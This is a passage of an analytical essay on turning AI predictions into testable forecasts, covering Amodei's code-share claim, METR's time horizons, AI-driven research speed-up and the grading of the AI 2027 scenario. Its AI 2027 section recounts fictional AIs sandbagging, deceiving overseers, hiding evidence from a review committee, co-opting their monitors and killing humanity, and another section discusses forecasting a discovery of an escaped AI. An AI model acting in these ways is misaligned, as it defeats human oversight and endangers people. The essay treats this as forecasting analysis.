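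This prediction has a threshold and a rough date, but no agreed source of data and no one to judge the result. The quantity is also unclear, since "the code" could mean all the code in the world or only Anthropic's. The twelve-month part is only about what "may" happen, so almost no outcome could prove it wrong.

The six months ended in September 2025. That month Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In another interview that autumn, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, and Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

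Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* collects these remarks and concludes that the prediction failed. Redwood read it generously, as a prediction about Anthropic alone, and counted only merged code, which is code added to a shared codebase. It estimated that AI was writing about half of this code in October 2025, though 90% on a minority of teams. Its evidence included private conversations with Anthropic staff, which outsiders can't check.

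According to measurements published later in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged in May 2026. The company's leaders had estimated 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the measured figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and people didn't write all the remaining lines. So even fourteen months after the prediction, the published figure for merged code doesn't settle whether Claude had passed 90%.

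| What "the code" covers | Estimates | Had AI reached 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| All code written worldwide | No reliable figure | Almost certainly not |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | No, if Redwood is right |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% in October 2025 | Probably |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Perhaps |

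Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was kinder to Amodei. It revisited the prediction after a year and judged that he hadn't been exactly right, but that AI might well be generating 90% or more of the lines of code written that day. This was a guess about all code, made six months after the deadline. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei* objected to counting every line in the world, because a simple script can produce any number of them.

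Figures from other companies don't help much. In *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, Thubron lists 75% for Google and 20–30% for some of Microsoft's code, but warns that some companies count new code, others shipped code, and others any work that AI assisted. On the most natural reading, Amodei was right that AI would soon write most of Anthropic's code, but wrong about how soon the share would reach 90%.

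He could have avoided most of the dispute with a wording like this:

> In September 2025, AI will write at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's main codebase. Anthropic will publish the share and its counting method by the end of the year. If it doesn't, an auditor both sides accept will decide from the company's records. The probability of this forecast is 65%.

The 65% is Redwood's reconstruction, which assumes Amodei considered four and a half months the most likely midpoint. A forecast worded this way would still not measure how much AI was helping. Redwood guessed that engineers with AI writing 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to add code of little value. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

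### Why "AGI" makes a poor threshold

Many forecasts give a date for AGI, but definitions of the term differ. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* uses it to mean AI that can replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

A system that could do any job done entirely at a computer about as well as a typical employee, but couldn't operate a robot, would be AGI by the looser of the two standards in Second Thoughts, because it could replace most remote workers. It wouldn't be AGI by OpenAI's definition, because it would only equal people at office work and couldn't do nursing, building or farming. Two people who had both forecast AGI by 2028 could agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether they had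 been right.

Each definition also leaves something for the forecast's judge to decide. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. An AI may be able to replace a worker without having replaced anyone, perhaps because it costs too much or the law requires a person to do the job.

In the same March 2025 interview, Amodei said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that within two to four years, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work. The forecast gives a probability and a range of dates, but it combines two thresholds that AI might reach years apart. For example, a model might match Nobel Prize winners in physics and chemistry but still be unable to run a payroll department.

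deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, makes a similar complaint about "runaway AI". Without criteria for recognizing it, he argues, nobody could ever declare a prediction of it incorrect. He is right about the phrase, but forecasters can do without it. They can forecast the particular things they expect such an AI to do, and people who reject the label can still check the result.

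### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, introduced in March 2025, puts easy and difficult tasks on one scale according to how long people take to do them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, because two is twice one and half of four.

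METR then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h* × 0.25^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. A forecast of "an eight-hour time horizon" therefore needs to include the success rate.

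The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An AI with a two-hour horizon can also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

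In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and they found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The full title of their report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that the tasks become too easy for the best models. Most tasks in METR's original set took people eight hours or less, and in its February progress report METR (2026) called even an expanded set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. By May it was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks take a lot of skilled work to prepare. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, for example, takes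 3,200 hours.

Another reason is that a program can't mark work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks in the November update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had similarly found that progress was speeding up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much in other work.

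Changing the tasks also changes old results. When METR expanded its set of tasks in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models hadn't changed (METR, 2026). A forecast that the horizon will pass 24 hours should therefore name the set of tasks. METR couldn't reliably measure a 24-hour horizon with the set it was using in August, but the best models have already passed 24 hours on the new tasks.

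Growth rates may be safer to forecast than levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A forecaster could predict that the time horizon will double at least three times during 2027 on an unchanged set of tasks, though the set would need to include tasks of several hundred hours to measure the longer horizons.

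Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers METR's tasks contrived and the sample of people small and biased. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so going from one hour to two may not be the same improvement as going from 16 to 32. We can still settle a forecast about METR's number despite these objections, but they affect what we can conclude from it.

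### Naam's comparison with real work

Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* in November 2026 that benchmark figures greatly overstate what AI does in real research. OpenAI and Google had published data on how often agents completed tasks from the companies' own staff, and Naam used the data to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extending METR's trend gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He also argued that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied.

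Naam had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible tasks and faulty tools. We can roughly check Naam's number against OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which gives October success rates of 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat these as results for tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a doubling scale, a curve of the kind METR uses fits with a *β* of about 0.66. The curve passes 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, which matches Naam's number, but the 16-minute estimate relies on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either band.

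The gap is much smaller at a 50% success rate, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours, than at 80%, where it is 33-fold. This comparison is crude, because the models and tasks differ. But METR's testers were new to each task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. That might explain most of the gap at 50%. At 80% it would leave a factor of three or more unexplained, which suggests that agents fail at short, real tasks more often than METR's tests would lead us to expect.

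METR had already conceded part of Naam's point. It warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. This matters for Naam's claim that the gap is growing, because the overall success rate depends on the mix of tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If staff gave them equal numbers of both, the overall rate would be 52%. If staff came to trust the agents more and made four-fifths of the tasks coding ones, the rate would fall to about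 36%, even though the agents were no worse. We don't know how much of the slow growth this explains, and the mix could also have shifted towards easier work.

A forecaster can use either measure as long as they name it in the question. METR's tasks suit forecasts about what agents can do under test conditions, and OpenAI's data suit forecasts about how much work its staff can hand over to agents.

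### Models that outsiders can't see

A forecast about "the best AI model" is ambiguous when companies keep their strongest models to themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once but otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks this argument is untenable once the company's internal models are included, and that they suggest progress at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Two forecasters could therefore disagree about whether progress had sped up because they counted different models.

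The simplest solution is to forecast only public models. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public, and it doesn't test every model, so the question should also include a rule for settling it if METR never tests the relevant one.

If the forecast covers unreleased models, somebody with access to them must settle it. METR had such access at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. The criteria should therefore name the evaluator and the exact result it must publish, such as "at least twice the earlier rate", and specify what happens if the company removes that result.

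Otherwise, the question can close later than the date it covers. A question about the best model that existed in December 2026 could close in December 2027, when the company may have released the model or described it in an official document. Redwood suggests trusting precise claims in such documents more than an executive's remarks in interviews, because the company has more ways of catching errors in the documents.

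### Converting "AI will soon do the research itself"

Someone who says this might mean anything from agents that run experiments overnight to a company without researchers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a more specific forecast from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a chance of over 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. His forecast includes a date and a probability, but "fully train" could mean starting a training run that people had designed, or designing everything from scratch.

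To make the vaguer claim testable, we first have to define its terms. "Soon" can become "by the end of 2027". "The research" can mean AI research, including choosing what to investigate, and "itself" can mean that nobody helps the AI between the assignment and the final report.

The next step is to find a measure and check where it stands today, and there are several candidates.

- OpenAI's figure for tasks of four to eight hours is 35%, and the company has published updates. But its staff choose the tasks.
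- In a small randomized trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures help for a person, so even a huge speed-up wouldn't show AI working alone.
- METR's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives results between $0 and $3,300 for six models that were trying to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents worked alone, but METR had set their goal.

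A carelessly worded forecast might already have come true. In April 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. The forecast "AI will outperform researchers on an open research problem" was therefore true by April. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

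METR's request for new tests of AI came closer to the missing part, since the models had to think of something worth doing. A question built on that idea might read:

> This forecast applies if METR or another evaluator that no AI developer controls publishes a comparison covering at least ten topics in AI research by 31 December 2027. On each topic, an AI system must choose a question, run the experiments and write a report without human help, and a professional researcher must do the same in four weeks with the same computing budget. If such a study is published, there is a 30% probability that expert reviewers who don't know who wrote each report will rate the median AI report at least as highly as the median human report. A person named in advance will decide whether a published study meets these terms. If nobody publishes one by the deadline, the forecast is void.

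The 30% is only an example. The forecast is void if no study is run, because counting it as failed would reward sceptics whenever nobody paid for a study. The human side alone would take 1,600 hours and cost $240,000 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for its expenditure horizon. Anyone who can't afford that could forecast OpenAI's 35% figure instead, though OpenAI's staff choose the tasks behind it.

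This conversion leaves out some of what people worry about. Reviewers can judge whether a report looks promising, but it may take years to find out whether the idea was good. Four weeks is also short for research. More importantly, AI could greatly accelerate AI research without ever working alone. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before, while people still set the direction. If the speedup rose to ten times, the forecast could still turn out false because the AI chose questions slightly less well than a professional.

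### Converting a hidden-takeover claim

"An AI has escaped and is running somewhere" can't fail, because no search covers everywhere. A forecast that somebody will *discover* such an AI by a given date can fail. Here is a first attempt:

> By 31 December 2027, researchers will find an AI running outside its developer's control.

Applying this wording to known cases exposes its faults. It is already true in a trivial sense, because of the models that anyone can download. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were arguably outside OpenAI's control, but they were running in jobs that OpenAI had started. A customer might also set up an agent on a rented server and forget about it. None of these is an escaped AI surviving by itself, so a better version has to exclude them:

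> By 31 December 2027, a model's developer, a government AI institute or an evaluator such as METR will publish evidence that an AI model ran for at least 30 consecutive days on computers outside its developer's control. No person will have installed it there or directed it during that time, and the 30 days will fall between 1 January 2026 and 31 March 2027. If independent researchers make the discovery, one of these bodies must confirm it. A person named in advance will decide doubtful cases from public documents. If no such evidence appears by the deadline, the forecast is wrong. The probability that the forecast is right is 1%.

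The deadline is nine months after the last possible day of the escape to allow for slow discoveries, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its January intrusion. The rule about confirmation guards against hoaxes without excluding groups such as the Nightingale Collective. OpenAI later accepted that its own agents were responsible for what the Collective found on DseWiki.

The 1% is again an example. Ignoring false reports, it is the product of two guesses:

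P(published discovery) = P(it happened) × P(someone finds and publishes it in time, given that it happened)

Someone might put the chance that the event happens at 4%, and the chance that it is discovered by the deadline if it does happen at 25%. If the deadline passes without a discovery, their probability that it happened should fall from 4% to about 3%. If they had thought discovery 80% likely, it should fall to about 0.8%. Publishing only the combined probability of 1% hides this difference, so it is worth publishing both estimates.

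A forecast that someone will publish evidence of an escaped AI depends on what people find and disclose, not only on whether escapes happen. If companies search harder next year, a published discovery will become more likely even if escapes become no more common. If lawyers or intelligence agencies keep a discovery secret, the forecast will fail even though an escape happened. It would help to record how much searching took place and how often the searchers found activity that someone had planted as a test.

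The wording also excludes some dangerous cases, such as a model that does its damage in three days or one that a criminal deliberately releases and then loses control of. And even if the forecast came true, that wouldn't show that a takeover had begun, because a model could survive for a month on a neglected server without gaining control over anything important.

The claim that an AI takeover is fully concealed can't be turned into a forecast that would test it, because people who believe the claim and people who think it is nonsense should both expect that nobody will discover a takeover.

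## How to score a detailed forecast, with AI 2027 as the example

A long scenario can't be scored with a single yes or no, as a well-worded question can, because it contains dozens of connected predictions, and some may come true early, others late and others never. The best-known scenario about AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that stands for whichever American developer is in the lead. OpenBrain's AI systems take over its programming in early 2027 and can do its research by the autumn. In October 2027 the story splits into a "slowdown" ending, in which people stay in control, and a "race" ending, in which an AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

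### Three kinds of statement

Many of the statements in AI 2027 are numbers with dates. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, the stock market rises 30% that year, and in March 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of the best human programmer faster and cheaply. Anyone can check such statements once their dates arrive, though they have to substitute a real company for OpenBrain, which is fictional.

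Other statements are descriptions that take judgment to score. For example, AI 2027 describes the AI agents of mid-2025 as "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice, and two fair-minded people could disagree about whether that was true.

The race ending also has a long stage in which the AIs conceal their aims. Just before that stage, in September 2027, OpenBrain finds evidence that its newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving it. Adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been holding back on purpose. Probes of its internal workings also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. Each sign could have an innocent explanation. An employee leaks a memo about them, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system. A few quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the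 underlying problem.

Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop the project and "makes sure such evidence never appears". The older AIs that monitor it are either obsolete or on its side, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system itself. People who had predicted disaster are mocked. By 2029 most diseases have cures, and most people believe that researchers have solved the problem of giving AI the right goals. In mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons.

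An observer in 2029 would see plenty of change, including factories full of robots, and would know that the AIs could overpower humanity. The AIs' intentions would be much harder to see. Both a loyal AI and a disloyal one waiting for a safer moment would do useful work and pass their tests, so good behaviour would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Someone who said in 2028 that people had already lost control would be making a hidden-takeover claim. In the story they would be right, because December 2027 was probably the last month in which people could have kept control. The takeover isn't fully concealed, though, because Agent-4 left traces in 2027 and nobody could miss the attack in 2030.

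### The pace multiplier

To score the dated numbers, the authors ask how fast reality is moving compared with the story. Their *pace multiplier* is 1 if progress matches the scenario, 0.5 if it is half as fast and 2 if it is twice as fast. To adjust a date, one divides:

actual waiting time = waiting time in the scenario ÷ pace multiplier

At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it places 24 months ahead arrives after about 37 months (24 ÷ 0.65). The table applies this calculation to three milestones, counting from April 2025.

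| Milestone in the race ending | Date in AI 2027 | At 65% of the pace | At 90% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2028 | June 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | November 2028 | November 2027 |
| AI much better than the best people at every intellectual task | December 2027 | May 2029 | April 2028 |

The calculation assumes that the whole timeline stretches by the same factor, which early results can't confirm. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, concluded that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. If something due after four months takes five, the delay may stay at one month, and an event due after 24 months will take 25. Or progress may continue at 80% of the predicted pace, and the same event will take 30 months.

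### The grading of February 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's first results from grading its own scenario, puts overall progress on the numerical predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
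| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| 80% time horizon on coding tasks | Curve on the original graph | 66% of the pace |
| The same | Corrected curve | 104% of the pace |

AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise 13 points from 72%, the best at the time of writing, but it rose only 2.5 points. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, while the company's valuation took several months longer than predicted to reach $500 billion.

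The score for the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve is used. The authors had drawn the curve on their original graph incorrectly. They reported that AI was far behind that curve but slightly ahead of one their model actually produced. A strict marker would grade the publication against the incorrect curve, because that is what readers saw in April 2025. Someone who wants to know whether the authors' model works should use the corrected one.

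They graded the descriptions less precisely and considered most of them on pace. They admitted that some had been easy to get right. For example, one passage about how companies train models was already true when they wrote it. They had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now estimated a lead of zero to two months. A reader asked in the comments how they could grade this without saying which company was in the lead. They had also predicted that models in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They listed this as a possible counterexample but didn't decide whether it counted, because the prediction covered only unprompted behaviour, and users had prompted some of Grok's.

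If the 65% pace continued, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they shifted the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The regrading of August 2026

Six months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. The update dropped some expired predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among the worst results in February. That is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but some of the apparent improvement since February may come from the change of list, so the two grades aren't directly comparable.

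The authors called their forecast of public salience, meaning how much the public thinks about AI, their biggest error. The survey they had chosen showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, because it seemed to them that AI was much more salient than a year before. When a reader objected, one of them agreed that someone who knew nothing else should trust the survey over the authors' impressions.

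The scenario also missed on China. It has the Chinese government commit itself to AI in mid-2026 and start merging the country's research into one giant project, but as far as the authors could tell, nothing like that had happened. They still thought it reasonable that China had about 12% of the world's AI computing power. By one index, its best models were about four months behind, fairly close to the six months in the scenario.

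### The surprise of November 2026

The largest change followed METR's report on Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

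From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Their figure is easy to approximate by hand, since a pace of 1.9 exceeds the old pace of 1 by 0.9, and adding 80% of that, about 0.7, to the old pace gives 1.7. They estimated that this put reality five months ahead of the scenario, so 24 months of the story had taken about 19, a pace multiplier of nearly 1.3.

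Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at under 4%. Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on a *superhuman AI researcher* before 2029, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the authors now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development.

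METR's estimate of 1.7 is much less certain than it looks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. With 1.4, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up due to AI of only 1.3, which would have surprised far fewer people. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. According to Infobae, METR also warned that its index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But if AI automates more of the research, the current figure may understate the future speed-up.

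Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling this. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement). A general acceleration has some independent support. In April, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, rather than to AI doing the research.

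The authors tried several ways of turning METR's figure into a date. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their own model with many different settings and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027. That last method deserves some suspicion, because the model had just failed and the few runs that happened to fit may have reached the right speed for the wrong reasons. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

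#### Numbers due at the end of 2026

In February the authors listed what the scenario implied for the end of the year, so a few of its predictions can nearly be scored. One was that the leading company would have annualized revenue of $55 billion. Anthropic has already passed that, whichever way one counts its revenue. Another was that AI would complete coding tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at an 80% success rate. METR's figure for the best public models is 27 hours at a 50% success rate, so the figure at 80% must be lower. The tasks have changed and the companies' internal models may do better, but AI appears to be well behind the scenario on this measure. Whether the authors seem too cautious or too bold therefore depends on whether one looks only at revenue or only at time horizons.

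### How much the grade depends on the grader

The authors score their own predictions, which is a reason for doubt, but so far there is little sign that they have been generous with the numbers. They published each prediction and result in a spreadsheet, and their 65% was harsher than the outside estimate of a month's delay. Their scoring of the descriptions is more worrying, because it is easy for authors to judge that their own description "seems fairly accurate".

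The choice of averaging method matters more. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions in February were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. The authors averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and their median was 84%.

To see why the two methods differ, suppose seven predictions about computing all progress at 100% of the predicted pace, and eight others, in four categories of two, all progress at 50%. The average of the 15 predictions is 73%, but the average of the five categories is 60%. The authors had a good reason for their choice, since they were mainly uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of computing, not about how much computing there would be. Still, the choice shifts an event due after 24 months by about eight months, since it would arrive after about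 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 29 months at 84%.

Averaging speeds also gives a different answer from averaging dates. Suppose an event is due after 24 months, and one measure runs at 50% of the predicted pace and another at 150%. Their average is 100%, which suggests that the event will come on time. But the first measure implies 48 months and the second 16, an average of 32. If the event requires both kinds of progress, the slower one implies that it will come after 48 months.

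Baselines can change too. AI 2027's authors later cut their estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025, when the scenario begins. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was similar to their old one for the beginning. For example, they might have first put the speed-up at 10% in April 2025, then decided that it was really zero in April and rose to 10% by December. The increase over those eight months would be zero against the old baseline and ten percentage points against the new one. The forecast was wrong in both cases, but only the old baseline makes it look as if progress had stopped.

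### Gary Marcus's criticism

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI industry, called AI 2027 a work of fiction. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario* (2025), he objected that the scenario describes one path in vivid detail without giving the probability of each step, and that vivid stories seem more likely than they are. He imagined eight necessary steps, each with a 5% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

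The multiplication is correct, but the steps in the story aren't independent. An AI that could do all of a company's programming would make automated research much more likely. If the first step has a 5% chance and each later step has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 0.14% chance, or 1 in 700. That is still small, but it is tens of millions of times larger than Marcus's figure. It also covers only this particular story, and people could lose control of AI in many other ways.

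The authors accept that their exact story is improbable. They described it from the start as one of many possible futures, and they offered prizes for alternatives. They wrote in such detail because they thought the project would lose much of its value if it made only the abstract claim that a clever AI would somehow win. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving the goals that the AIs develop in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and says that any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

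Marcus also argued that each late step would delay everything after it. The pace multiplier already allows for that, so his point supports a later date more than it refutes the scenario. He was wrong to expect that agents that help with AI research would remain at the "just a demo" stage for years. By October 2026 Anthropic's researchers were using such systems every day, and METR attributed most of the company's acceleration to them. But he was right that the scenario's supporting research made superhuman coding in 2027 little more than a possibility. By his reading, only one of the three forecasts in that research gave it at least a 50% chance. The steps after coding have much less support.

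Readers can easily mistake the dates in a scenario for median forecasts. The authors added a note to AI 2027 in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance in 2027, 15% in each of 2028 and 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is the end of 2029.

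### Revising a date and escaping refutation

Popper complained that Marx's followers reinterpreted their predictions after the predictions failed. Forecasters who never changed their dates would be ignoring evidence, but changing them repeatedly can look like what Popper described. An honest revision leaves the old forecast on record as wrong and replaces it with one that could also prove wrong, rather than changing what the old forecast meant so that it no longer counts as a failure. It also helps if the forecaster gives a reason that others can check and has shown that contrary evidence would move the date the other way.

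#### The lengthening of 2025

In July 2025, the authors moved their median forecast for a superhuman coder about a year and a half later. They replaced their model in December. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, and assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following The Guardian, reported in its headline that Kokotajlo had changed his mind.

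This looks mostly like honest revision. AI 2027 announced the changes, dated them on its own page and left the original story in place. There was also some evidence for the changes, from a randomized trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. That evidence was weak, because METR (2026) later found that some of the same programmers were about 18% faster with AI, though the range ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. The later experiment had also lost some of the people and tasks that AI helped most.

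The note about medians is more awkward, because it appeared seven months after publication and made the date sound less firm. But the distinction dates from the launch. Co-author Scott Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder at the time was 2030. The scenario itself was less clear, because it called the progress of 2027 "roughly our median guess", which could refer to how quickly AI would improve once coding was automated or to when that would happen.

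#### The shortening of 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. The authors had said they would update in both directions, and they did. Moving the date closer lets anyone check their main forecast in about a year, which someone trying to escape refutation would avoid.

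They also let readers see how badly their model had done. Because they had published a distribution, they had to admit that the model gave November's result a probability of less than 4%. A forecaster who had said only that a large speed-up was "possible but unlikely" could have claimed that the result was no great surprise. December's revision was based on the assumption that AI would give only modest help before it could do all the coding. If METR is right, November's evidence shows that this assumption was wrong.

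In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses forecasters of a different fault, updating too slowly. Many of the updates after METR's report looked to him like people correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. If onlookers could tell that the forecasters would shorten their dates, the forecasters should have shortened them sooner, because a forecast should already account for any revision that can be predicted. This is a criticism of their judgement, which is different from accusing them of evasion.

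The new forecast applies only if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown", which could become an excuse if the prediction fails. In August the authors had admitted that their earlier documents implied something else, and clarified that their forecasts assumed progress as fast as technically feasible. The condition is reasonable, because a forecast of what AI can do shouldn't fail because governments ban the work. But Amodei had called for a voluntary slowdown in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had supported him. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, the authors could blame a slowdown that their critics say never happened. They could prevent this by stating now what would count as a slowdown, such as the leading companies training no larger model for six months.

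The remark about public salience came closest to evasion. Switching to a better survey after a bad result can't change the score of the old prediction, though the new survey could be a sensible choice for next year's. The grading includes the bad result, which is why readers know about it.

### What the grades can't reach

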